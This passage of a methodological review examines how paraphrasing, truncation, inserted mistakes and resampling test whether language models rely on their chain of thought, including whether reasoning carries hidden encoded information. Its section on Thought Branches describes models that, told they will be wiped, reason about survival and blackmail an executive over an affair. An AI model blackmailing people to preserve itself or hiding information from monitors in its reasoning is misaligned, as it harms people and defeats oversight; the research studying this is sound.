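The researchers also trained simple classifiers to recognise edited reasoning from the target model's internal activity. The classifiers reached 99.6% accuracy on paraphrases, higher than on most other edits. The models clearly process paraphrased and original reasoning differently, but this doesn't show that the difference causes the models' lower accuracy.

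### How style carries over

Models also pick up style from earlier turns of a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) examines conversations in which one model wrote the first four replies and another took over. The paper concerns companies that resell access to an expensive model and secretly substitute a cheaper one partway through a conversation. The study did not edit reasoning or measure accuracy, so it shows only that style carries over.

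After a new model took over a conversation from another, a classifier trained to recognise the writing of 11 models estimated who had written the new model's first reply. The odds it gave to the earlier model were about 680 times higher than when the new model had written the conversation from the start. The effect was still large six turns later. Copying doesn't explain this. When the new model was DeepSeek's, only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences it wrote appeared in the history, and hiding them from the classifier made no difference.

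Tian then had other models rewrite the history before the new model replied. The handoff had shifted replies by 6.5 units on the logarithmic scale of the classifier's score. Paraphrasing by GPT-6 Luna removed 2.7 of those units and by Qwen2.5-7B 4.3, so the result depended on which model did the paraphrasing. When a third model restated the same content in its own style, the replies became more like that model's writing, and the odds in its favour rose about sevenfold.

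Some of these rewrites also lost important content. Two people checked 100 of them, and Tian estimated that this happened in 6% to 18% of all the rewrites, after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. The lower figure counts cases both people identified, and the higher counts cases either did. An automatic check caught only 17% to 38% of the severe cases, but most of those it missed were noticeably shorter than the original. Excluding all short rewrites reduced the sevenfold increase to about threefold.

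The two people who checked the rewrites agreed well on whether a rewrite had lost content. They agreed less well on whether its meaning had changed, because they disagreed about hedging. The same problem arises with a chain of thought. "N should be 62, I think" and "N = 62" state the same result with different confidence. A checker will accept the second as a paraphrase of the first only if they treat confidence as style rather than as part of the meaning. An evaluator needs to specify in the judge's instructions whether a change in confidence counts as a change in meaning, or measure hedging separately.

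Some models pick up another model's style much more readily than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 4.0 units towards the style of an open-weight model whose conversation it continued, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved only 0.2. The open-weight models moved by 6.8 to 12.9. If the same is true of reasoning, one helper's style could affect two targets very differently, even if the helper rewrites both targets' reasoning equally well.

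### Paraphrasing in the target's own style

One control is a paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the target's register. The table applies it to a short passage about the problem with the two-digit number, which is called N here. The passage contains a slip, because 512 divided by 8 is 64:

| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| Target's original | Okay, so 500 + N has to equal 9N − 12. Hmm, moving things over, 8N = 512, so N should be 62, I think. |
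| Plain paraphrase | Since 500 + N = 9N − 12, rearranging gives 8N = 512, and therefore N = 62. |
| Style-matched paraphrase | Alright, 9N − 12 must be the same as 500 + N. Let me see, rearranging that, 8N = 512, so I think N comes out at 62. |
| Plain paraphrase with doubt restored | Since 500 + N = 9N − 12, rearranging gives 8N = 512, so N should be 62, I think. |

All four versions contain the same equations and the same slip, so a check that compares the steps would accept every paraphrase. The target may well test its answer after "I think", which would show that 500 + 62 is 562 while 9 × 62 − 12 is 546 and lead it to correct the slip. It is more likely to answer 62 after "therefore N = 62".

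If accuracy falls after the plain paraphrase but not after the style-matched one, the change in style probably caused the drop. If it falls equally after both, the cause is something both paraphrases removed, such as a fact or information encoded in the wording.

Getting an editing model to imitate the target's style is difficult. Tian gave two editing models three sample passages each and asked them to rewrite text in another model's style. The editors removed the old style but didn't adopt the new one. The original texts in the two styles differed by 15 to 24 units on the classifier's scale, but the rewrites differed by at most 1.5. One of the editors, OLMo, left so much of its own style that the classifier attributed 38% of its rewrites to OLMo.

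Having the target do the rewriting works better, because it then uses its own style by default. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) includes a prompt for this, written to produce training data. Gemini wrote a question with reasoning and an answer, and the target answered the same question. The target then received Gemini's reasoning and the first 500 characters of its own, and had to rewrite Gemini's logic in the style of that excerpt without copying any text.

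An evaluator would have to change parts of that prompt. It includes the question and lets the target reject an item that seems flawed, so the target might repair mistakes or refuse to paraphrase them. The evaluator should instruct the target to preserve mistakes and expressions of uncertainty. The share of usable rewrites can also differ between targets. From about 700 of Gemini's chains, Bandarkar and colleagues obtained 599 usable examples for GPT-OSS-120B but only 387 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, mostly because of formatting errors.

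The same paper includes a sham edit in the target model's own style. The researchers tested whether models answered questions better if their reasoning began with the original name of the person or place being asked about. They wrote an opening phrase in each model's style and tested it with and without the name. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 20.6% with no added text, 21.2% with the phrase alone and 22.2% with the phrase and the name, so more than a third of the total gain came with a phrase that contained no useful information. For the two other models in the comparison, the phrase alone made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

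### Checking the match

The evaluator should check that a style-matched paraphrase matches the original's style. A script can compare length, question marks and the number of expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check" per hundred words. It should also compare formatting, which Tian found to have a separate effect. Removing headings, bullet points and similar marks from the history accounted for 63% of the shift when a cheaper model from the same company took over, and for 23% with open-weight models.

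Another measure is *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The evaluator can use the target model to compute the perplexity of both the original and the paraphrase. If the paraphrase has a much higher perplexity, it is unlike what the target would write.

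A small change in perplexity is less informative, because an average over a whole text can hide a change in a few important words. Expressions of doubt, for example, make up a small part of most chains. In *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025), a language model paraphrased human solutions to mathematics problems, which lowered their perplexity under the model to be trained by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. A two-billion-parameter model trained on the paraphrases still reached 20% accuracy, compared with 17% for the original solutions, and a nine-billion-parameter model reached 37%, compared with 30%. The paraphrases may have helped for other reasons, such as clearer steps.

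If the choice between "hmm" and "wait" encodes hidden information, a paraphrase that copies each one will preserve it. The helper can instead choose these expressions at random while keeping the overall rate of hedging the same. It should also vary where they appear, but only among steps of similar certainty, because moving a doubt from an uncertain step to a certain one changes what the target will check.

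### Separating hedging from the helper's other habits

A style-matched paraphrase differs from a plain one in many ways besides hedging, including sentence length and vocabulary. To isolate hedging, the evaluator can adapt the double-rewrite method that Reber and colleagues developed for reward models. The helper first writes the plain paraphrase, then revises it to restore only the expressions of doubt. The second and fourth passages in the table above are such a pair. Both have the helper's phrasing, so a difference in how often the target then reaches the correct answer is good evidence that hedging has an effect.

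The second rewrite can introduce more mistakes. If each rewrite changed the meaning of 5% of chains, almost 10% would be affected after two. This comparison also can't detect encoded reasoning, because the first rewrite would already have removed the encoding from both versions.

Using several helpers shows whether a result depends on one model's habits, as it did in Tian's experiment, but it won't remove a habit that the helpers share. Most models trained as assistants write in a similar confident, orderly way, so five of them might all delete the target's expressions of doubt and produce the same misleading result. At least one helper should be a model that expresses doubt in its own reasoning, or should be told to keep the target's hedging.

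Separating the effect of style from that of the amount of editing requires varying both. The helper can paraphrase either the last step or everything before the cut, and write a plain and a style-matched version of each. Suppose a target is correct 95% of the time when it continues from its unedited reasoning, and paraphrasing only the last step barely changes this in either style. If accuracy falls to 82% after a plain paraphrase of the whole text and to 91% after a style-matched one, the change in style accounts for nine of the 13 points lost. The other four come from rewriting the whole text, which could lose content, break a code or remove the target's own words.

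The same problem affects inserted mistakes. The target is less likely to check a false step that the helper states firmly, so firm wording raises the sensitivity score and hesitant wording lowers it. To avoid this, the evaluator can write each mistake with the same confidence the target expressed in the original step, so that "I think it's 144" becomes "I think it's 124".

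## Truncation and the position of the stated answer

Truncation does not reword the reasoning, so the text that remains keeps its meaning and style. But the result of an early-answering test also depends on how the evaluator asks for the answer and whether the remaining text already states it.

### Where to cut

Evaluators can cut reasoning by length, sentence or step. Cutting by length can split an equation, and cutting by sentence counts even "Hmm." as a unit. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) mostly cut at fixed shares of the reasoning, from 10% to 90%, because reasoning length varied so much between models and problems. They found similar trends when they cut by sentence or after a fixed amount of text.

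Steps are closer to units of thought but harder to identify. Many researchers start a new step at every blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, point out that this can split a piece of code or a long derivation, so they start a new step only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also starts a new step before sentences that open with words such as "So", "Wait" or "However", and merges any step shorter than 12 words into the previous one.

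A helper can choose boundaries by meaning, but Wang and colleagues warn that its boundaries change from run to run and that it may alter the reasoning while marking them. The evaluator can prevent such alterations by having the helper return only the number of the sentence to cut after and letting a script make the cut.

A helper that tidies the ending of a target's reasoning might add a conclusion the target had not reached. The risk is greater if the helper has seen the correct answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that models wrote with and without seeing the answer. Showing the answer raised the share of chains that stated it in their first fifth by 20.8 percentage points, though the effect depended on the instructions.

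A helper can also truncate reasoning in a test of something else, such as paraphrasing. The paraphrasing prompt in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* told the helper to stop before the final answer if the reasoning contained one. Paraphrasing late in the reasoning could therefore remove the answer as well as change the wording.

### Asking for an answer too early

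A model's own reasoning rarely stops in the middle of a thought, so an evaluator who cuts it off there has to force an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses a common method, which adds the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer. The target may respond differently because this input is unusual rather than because it needed the missing steps.

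Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, gave Qwen3-32B the first 10% of its reasoning on competition mathematics problems, and from that point had it both continue freely and answer immediately. At least six of eight free continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. On one problem, which asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

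Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the forcing phrase. As evidence, they report a gap of 39 to 45 points with phrases that opened a box for the answer, and 56 to 94 points with other phrases. But a free continuation also lets the model compute more, so in all eight attempts it could have solved the sum from the question even if it did not have the answer at the cut. The gap fell below five points once the model had 70% of its reasoning. This fits both explanations, because by then a request for the answer is less abrupt and less work remains.

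The target may also continue reasoning after the cut. When Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning early on hard problems, the models sometimes wrote answers up to ten times longer than usual that contained the missing reasoning. Making the models start with the answer usually shortened their responses in mathematics and lowered accuracy. In programming, this had little effect because the models often continued reasoning in code comments. An evaluator who wants a test without regeneration should therefore score only the first answer and check that no reasoning comes before it.

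### When the last line states the answer

Many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 18." If an edit changes this line to "The answer is 19," a target that copies it will answer 19. The evaluator may then conclude that the last steps of the reasoning were the most important, even though the target only copied the stated answer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this using the reference solutions to GSM8K's word problems. A script corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping operators and adding one to numbers. Garcia then repeated the test without the answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters:

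| Part corrupted | With answer line | Without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.760 with the answer line and by 0.040 without it, a ratio of 19. Garcia describes this as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but the table in the paper lists the 0.760 result under 100 problems. The ratio is also imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.008 to 0.072. Even if the 0.760 were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95. Still, the gap between the two losses is too large for the sample-size discrepancy or the imprecision to explain.

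Without the answer line, corrupting any one third of the solution had little effect, possibly because the two intact thirds contained enough information to recover the answer. The model answered only 6% of the problems correctly from the question alone, so the small effect doesn't show that it ignored the solution.

In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately on 300 problems. Qwen 2.5-3B was correct 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong.

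Qwen3-8B is an exception to this pattern. With the answer line in place, it answered all 100 problems correctly whichever third Garcia corrupted. On 299 problems without the line, corrupting the last third lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence can introduce new errors. When Garcia used a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put an unwanted minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A plainer sentence reduced the problem, but accuracy was still 27%, compared with 61% with the original line. Evaluators who use another model to smooth the end of truncated reasoning should therefore first test several closing sentences on unedited reasoning.

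Stated answers also affect truncation. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave models increasing portions of another model's reasoning and recorded when each first answered correctly. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, 94.5% of first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer when the models had to answer immediately. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.

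The 94.5% may be slightly too high, because the researchers searched for the correct number anywhere in the text, and it could appear by coincidence in an earlier calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The models could often answer these questions without much of the reasoning.

### Correct reasoning with a wrong ending

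Garcia also left the reasoning correct and changed only the answer line, so that it contradicted the calculation above it. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Problems | Followed the wrong line | Correct despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 200 | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, stronger wording | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, standard wording | 100 | 59% | 41% |
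| Mistral-7B | 500 | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 6% | 93% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 1% | 94% |

The headline range of 63% to 100% for models with three to seven billion parameters leaves out Phi-3-mini and the standard wording for Qwen 2.5-7B. The 100% also depends on Garcia's decision to ignore signs when matching answers, which counted −260 as a match for 260. Garcia did this because the seven-billion-parameter models often added a minus sign. With exact matching, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line on 30% of problems, though it never gave the correct answer under either rule.

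The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it on 2% of problems instead of 59%. The effect also occurred when the reasoning didn't come from an outside source. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong line at the end of its own reasoning in 69% of 147 cases.

### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from one author, many of the results are based on 100 problems, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters. The effect also shrinks as models get larger and almost disappears in Qwen 2.5-32B.

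Even a model that rarely follows a wrong answer line can be affected by whether the solution includes one. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's score by 17 points with the answer line and by two points without it. Garcia concludes that this difference disappears at 32 billion parameters, because a model of that size lost at most two points when the solutions had no answer line. Showing that the line no longer matters would also require corrupting solutions that include it.

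An earlier study suggests that much larger models can also be vulnerable. In *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the result in its reasoning, changing 388 to 389, and gave the reasoning back to the model with the question. R1 redid the multiplication and reached two correct numbers that add up to the original result, but gave the altered result as their sum.

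Cui and colleagues also changed one digit in the reasoning for six word problems. They scored each model on a scale from 0.5 (it always resisted the change) to 1 (it always adopted the altered digit). R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. R1's score seems to come from only three problems, because it stopped without an answer on the others.

Cui and colleagues also departed from a standard perturbation test by pasting the altered reasoning into the user's message and describing it as the model's previous thought. They gave every model reasoning written by R1. The models could reason again before answering, which makes it more surprising that they copied the stated result, but they may have deferred to the user. The study shows that a stated result can override a capable model's own calculation, but it doesn't show how often this would happen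 with prefilled reasoning.

### Three checks before interpreting an edit

Garcia proposes three prerequisites for studies that corrupt reasoning to find out which parts matter. The first is a question-only control, which requires the target to be significantly more accurate with the reasoning than without it. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell from an unchanged answer whether the target used the reasoning.

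Suppose the question is whether 3,418 is divisible by 5. The target reasons that the last digit is 8 and that multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5, then answers no. The evaluator changes the 8 in the reasoning to a 5 and deletes everything after that sentence, but the target still answers no. It also answers no when it is given only the question. It may have ignored the edited sentence, or it may have read the sentence and corrected it by rechecking the number. The unchanged answer doesn't show which happened, whereas a change to yes would have shown that the edit had an effect.

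The same applies to a whole test set. Suppose two target models each score 96% with their full reasoning and 95% after an edit to the middle. If the first scores 94% from the question alone, its stable score reveals almost nothing about its use of the reasoning. If the second scores 10% from the question alone, it needs something in its reasoning, and its score after the edit suggests that it can either answer without the edited part or repair it.

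A model can write long, correct reasoning for a question that doesn't need it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the fastest of five runners. The model gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 after one step, then calculated the runners' speeds correctly over ten more steps, during which the probability never moved by more than 0.03.

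The evaluator can run the control on an open-weight model by prefilling the start of the final answer immediately after the question. Many commercial services don't allow prefill, so *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) instructs models on those services to give only the final answer. An instruction is a weaker control because the model may still reason first.

Some researchers use the control as a filter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) drops problems that the model can answer without reasoning, and those where reasoning adds less than 0.5 to its confidence in the correct answer. The remaining results are easier to interpret, but apply only to problems where reasoning helps a lot. Comparing two targets this way also requires problems that pass the filter for both.

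Garcia's second prerequisite is to report where the reasoning states the final answer. In mathematics, a script can find most of these statements by searching for boxed answers and phrases such as "the answer is". Roytburg and colleagues used such a script in their study of whether weaker models can follow stronger models' reasoning. They recalculated their scores without cases where the text given to the weaker model already contained the answer.

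The third prerequisite is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning separately. If the evaluator edits only the end, a large effect could come from either the calculation or the answer line. Garcia also recommends repeating all three edits without the answer line. If editing a different part then has the largest effect, the position of the answer probably caused the original result.

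### Checking a claim about late reasoning

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the influence of reasoning on the answer peaks 70% to 85% of the way through, and that later steps add little or do harm. The researchers corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the target's preference for the correct answer fell. A score of 0 means no change, and 100 means that the target no longer preferred the correct answer to the best alternative. The table shows the step with the highest average score for each model and task:

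| Task | Total steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the peak is the last step, so there are no later steps whose influence could fade.

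The researchers don't report how often the target model answered correctly when given only the question. This matters most for Gemma on the logic puzzles, where it answered 99% correctly and corrupting its reasoning increased its preference for the correct answer. The researchers conclude that Gemma's reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. Question-only accuracy near 99% would support this, but accuracy near 50%, the rate expected from guessing on these true-or-false questions, would suggest that Gemma needed at least part of its reasoning.

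The position of the stated answer could also explain why the peaks come late. In the paper's printed word problem, the last calculation gives 18 dollars, and the line after it repeats 18 as the answer. Corrupting an earlier step deletes both, while corrupting the last calculation leaves a wrong result at the end, where the target is most likely to copy it. The score could therefore peak near the end even if the target relied on every step equally.

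The study partly meets the third prerequisite, because it corrupts up to five positions in each chain. But an earlier corruption also deletes more of the reasoning, so the scores reflect both the error and the amount deleted. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

A second condition that cuts the reasoning at the same place but leaves the step correct would separate the effect of the cut from the effect of the error. Suppose the target's preference for the correct answer is 10 with the full reasoning, 4 when the reasoning stops after a correct fifth step, and 3 when it stops after a corrupted one. The study's formula gives a score of 70, but 60 of those points come from the cut and 10 from the error.

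## Whether the target or another model should write the edit

A script can truncate reasoning, but an inserted mistake or a paraphrase usually needs a writer. The options differ in what they hold fixed and in what else they can change:

| Writer of the edit | What it holds fixed | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Target, resampled at the point of the edit | Style, context and ability | The edit can only be something the target might have written anyway |
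| Target, prompted as an editor | Ability and much of the style | Blind spots and private conventions shared with the target |
| Sibling model | Part of the style and training | Some shared weaknesses and some unfamiliar text |
| Unrelated model | One helper for every target | Unfamiliar text, and skill that suits some targets better than others |
| Person | Close control over the meaning | Unfamiliar text and small samples |
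| Script | Exactly the same rule for every target | Edits that ignore the context |

If a copy of the target writes the paraphrase, it may preserve the encoded information that the paraphrase is meant to remove. For example, if the target encodes information in its choice between "hmm" and "wait", a copy that reads the same reasoning may make the same choice when it rewords a step. Lanham and colleagues used a copy of the target as their paraphraser, which somewhat weakens their finding of no encoded reasoning.

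An unrelated model is less likely to share such a habit, but its text may look out of place. A prompt can reduce the mismatch. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, the helper model was told to write a wrong step that matched the style and structure of the target's previous steps. Text from another model may also contain control markers that the target doesn't use. In *Allspark* (2026), where two models take turns writing one chain of thought, the evaluation software converts each passage to plain text, removes the writing model's markers and recounts the passage's length in the receiving model's tokens (the words and word pieces it reads).

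### Resampling the target in place

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue for letting the target write its own edits. Text that the target samples in place is on-policy, while handwritten sentences and sentences that the target wrote in a different context are off-policy.

In the study's main scenario, the target plays an AI assistant at a consulting firm. It learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair. The study collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528.

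The researchers wanted to insert sentences that might deter the model, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. The on-policy procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the chain at a chosen sentence. The researchers started with the five positions in each chain where resampling had affected the outcome most.
2. Have the target write a batch of candidate sentences from that point.
3. Keep the candidates that express the intended meaning, using the similarity of sentence embeddings.
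4. Let the target continue from a selected candidate, and record how often it still chooses blackmail.

For comparison, the researchers inserted handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' chains, and sentences the same model had written in other chains. These off-policy insertions mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions and in a second scenario, about whistleblowing.

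Macar and colleagues also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion, and repeated this for competition mathematics. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect and the share that shifted the target's plan. In the remaining cases, the target acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: maths | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Plan shift: maths |
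|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the target ignored only 11.4% of resampled sentences, less than half the rate for the other types. But resampled sentences shifted its plan only three to five percentage points more often than the other types did. Most of the difference in ignore rates comes from sentences that the target acknowledged without changing course, so these local reactions don't explain why the final outcomes differed so much.

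In mathematics, the target ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A resampled "let me check that" may also be so routine in mathematics that it often changes nothing. But resampled sentences also had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Many perturbation tests use mathematics problems, and the study gives little reason to expect resampling to produce stronger edits for them.

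### Context, authorship and content

A sentence's fit with the context seems to matter more than who wrote it. If authorship were the main advantage of resampling, sentences the same model wrote in other chains should also have done well. In the blackmail and mathematics tests, they did about as well as sentences by other models. They did better in the whistleblowing test, but handwritten sentences did better still.

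A language model also keeps no record of having written a sentence apart from the text itself. If a person typed exactly the sentence the target would have sampled, and it was split into the same tokens, the target would continue from it with the same probabilities. Who writes the edit can therefore affect the result only by changing the words or where the evaluator puts them.

The printed examples show how the words can differ. In one, the target had speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode and could interfere. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to that idea, and the target turned to a different plan. In another, a sentence from another model, "But I'm not sure", followed a plain statement of an email's contents. There was nothing obvious to doubt, and the target carried on.

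Resampled sentences may also state a stronger change of plan. "But is that ethical?" and "Blackmail would be wrong, so I'll write to the board" both express an ethical concern, but the second also states a decision. An embedding filter could accept both. If resampling produces more sentences of the second kind, part of its larger effect comes from what those sentences say.

In a further control, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent that could see word probabilities write the sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the words. The result also fits the explanation based on content, because a bland sentence such as "Let me think" is likely almost anywhere and changes little.

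An evaluator could separate these explanations by having an unrelated model reword each resampled sentence and putting the new version in the same place. The effect should remain if the content caused it and disappear if the wording did. The evaluator could also have a judge that doesn't know the source of each sentence rate how strongly the sentence calls for a change, then compare only sentences with equal ratings.

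Text that doesn't fit the context can still have a large effect if there is enough of it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models on problems they had already solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning with the opening fifth of a chain it had written for a different question. The models then solved an average of 74.9% of the mathematics problems and 59.1% of the coding problems. In mathematics, the figure ranged from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The inserted text was in the model's own style and still caused many failures, so the near-zero effects in the blackmail scenario may apply only to short insertions.

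### Edits the target would rarely write

Resampling takes many samples when the target seldom writes what the evaluator needs. If the target expresses doubt at a given point in 2% of samples, each usable edit takes 50 samples on average. In the mathematics test in *Thought Branches*, the standard error for resampled sentences was three times that for the other types. If the ratings varied equally across types, this implies there were about a ninth as many resampled sentences as sentences of each other type.

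Mistakes are even harder to get by resampling the target. A capable target may write "6 × 24 = 124" less than once in ten thousand attempts. The questions on which it often makes mistakes are probably hard for it, so a test that relied on resampled mistakes would leave out most easy questions. Prompting a copy of the target to write a mistake is faster, but the copy is then following an editing instruction and may write something the target would never write while reasoning.

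### Removed steps that come back

A target that regenerates its reasoning after an edit may restore what the evaluator removed, whichever model wrote the edit. Suppose a deleted step returns in 80% of regenerated chains, and the answer never changes in those chains but changes in 50% of the rest. A single deletion then changes only 10% of answers overall, which understates how often the answer changes when the target reasons without the step.

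Macar and colleagues measure this persistence as *resilience*. They remove a sentence, have the target continue from that point, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut the chain at the match and resample from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives.

The comparison of outcomes then includes only chains where the removed content never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

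The comparison has a selection problem because a chain that never returns to an idea may have taken a different approach for other reasons, and that approach can also affect the outcome. Resilience also depends on how much text follows the cut, since a longer continuation has more sentences that could match by chance. Evaluators should therefore compare steps at similar positions in the chain.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

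Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, tested whether models continue reasoning better when it comes from their own family. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B solved the 5,000 test problems in the MATH dataset. The researchers cut each solution at three points, defined by how much of its total log-probability had accumulated, and had smaller models from both families finish it. The table gives their accuracy:

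| Model that continued | Working alone | Gemma opening: 25% | 50% | 75% | Llama opening: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that belonging to the same family is decisive when one model continues another's reasoning. They cite a fall in accuracy from 60.8%, when Llama-3.1-70B finished its own solutions, to 36.2%, when Gemma-3-1B took over at the first cut. But Gemma-3-1B scores 36.3% alone, so its lower ability is enough to explain the fall. The highest score in the table also comes from models in different families, when Llama-3.1-8B continued Gemma's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse when given the first half of a larger Llama model's reasoning than it did alone.

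Comparing the average accuracy of the two same-family pairs with that of the two cross-family pairs separates the effect of family from the effect of ability. Each opening model and each continuing model appears once in each average, so differences in their general quality cancel out. Same-family pairs were 2.1 points more accurate at the 25% cut and 2.2 points more accurate at the 50% cut, but 0.2 points less accurate at the 75% cut. With 5,000 problems, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the advantage at the two earlier cuts is probably real, but it is small.

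The researchers put the opening in the user's message instead of prefilling it, and prefilling it might give a different result. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) did place complete chains of thought where the receiving model's own reasoning would go. They had another model remove any stated answers, then exchanged the chains among five models. On 100 medical calculation questions, the models averaged 32.0% accuracy with their own chains and 32.6% with those of the other four.

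The quality of the chain mattered much more than the match between the model that wrote it and the model that received it. Every model given QwQ-32B's chains scored between 34% and 39%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own chains but only 24% with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that weaker models given complete chains from stronger ones came within four points of the stronger models' accuracy on average. On AIME problems, however, much of the improvement came from copying the answer stated in the chain.

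In these studies, the target received reasoning meant to be correct, so the results don't show how models respond to deliberate mistakes by different writers. They do suggest that a difference between two helpers is more likely to come from their skill than from how familiar their text is to the target.

### Shared blind spots

A copy of the target may write mistakes that the target is unlikely to detect, because both assign high probability to the same wrong steps. This would raise the sensitivity score even if the target relied no more on its reasoning.

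Sibling models can share weaknesses too, and a weakness can pass from one model to another through correct examples. Li and Goyal also trained small Qwen models on correct solutions from three larger models. Those trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers poorly from interruptions, recovered less often than the others.

Research on *self-correction blind spots* examines whether models are worse at correcting errors in their own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The size of the blind spot is:

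blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot for 14 models that don't reason at length was 64.5%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, reached the correct answer on 91.6% of word problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message.

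The error's real author is the same in both conditions, so the blind spot depends on where the error appears. For this reason, Tsui limits the conclusion to the model's role in the conversation. An evaluator who prefilled edits from a copy of the target but pasted another model's edits into the user's message could mistake this effect for an effect of authorship.

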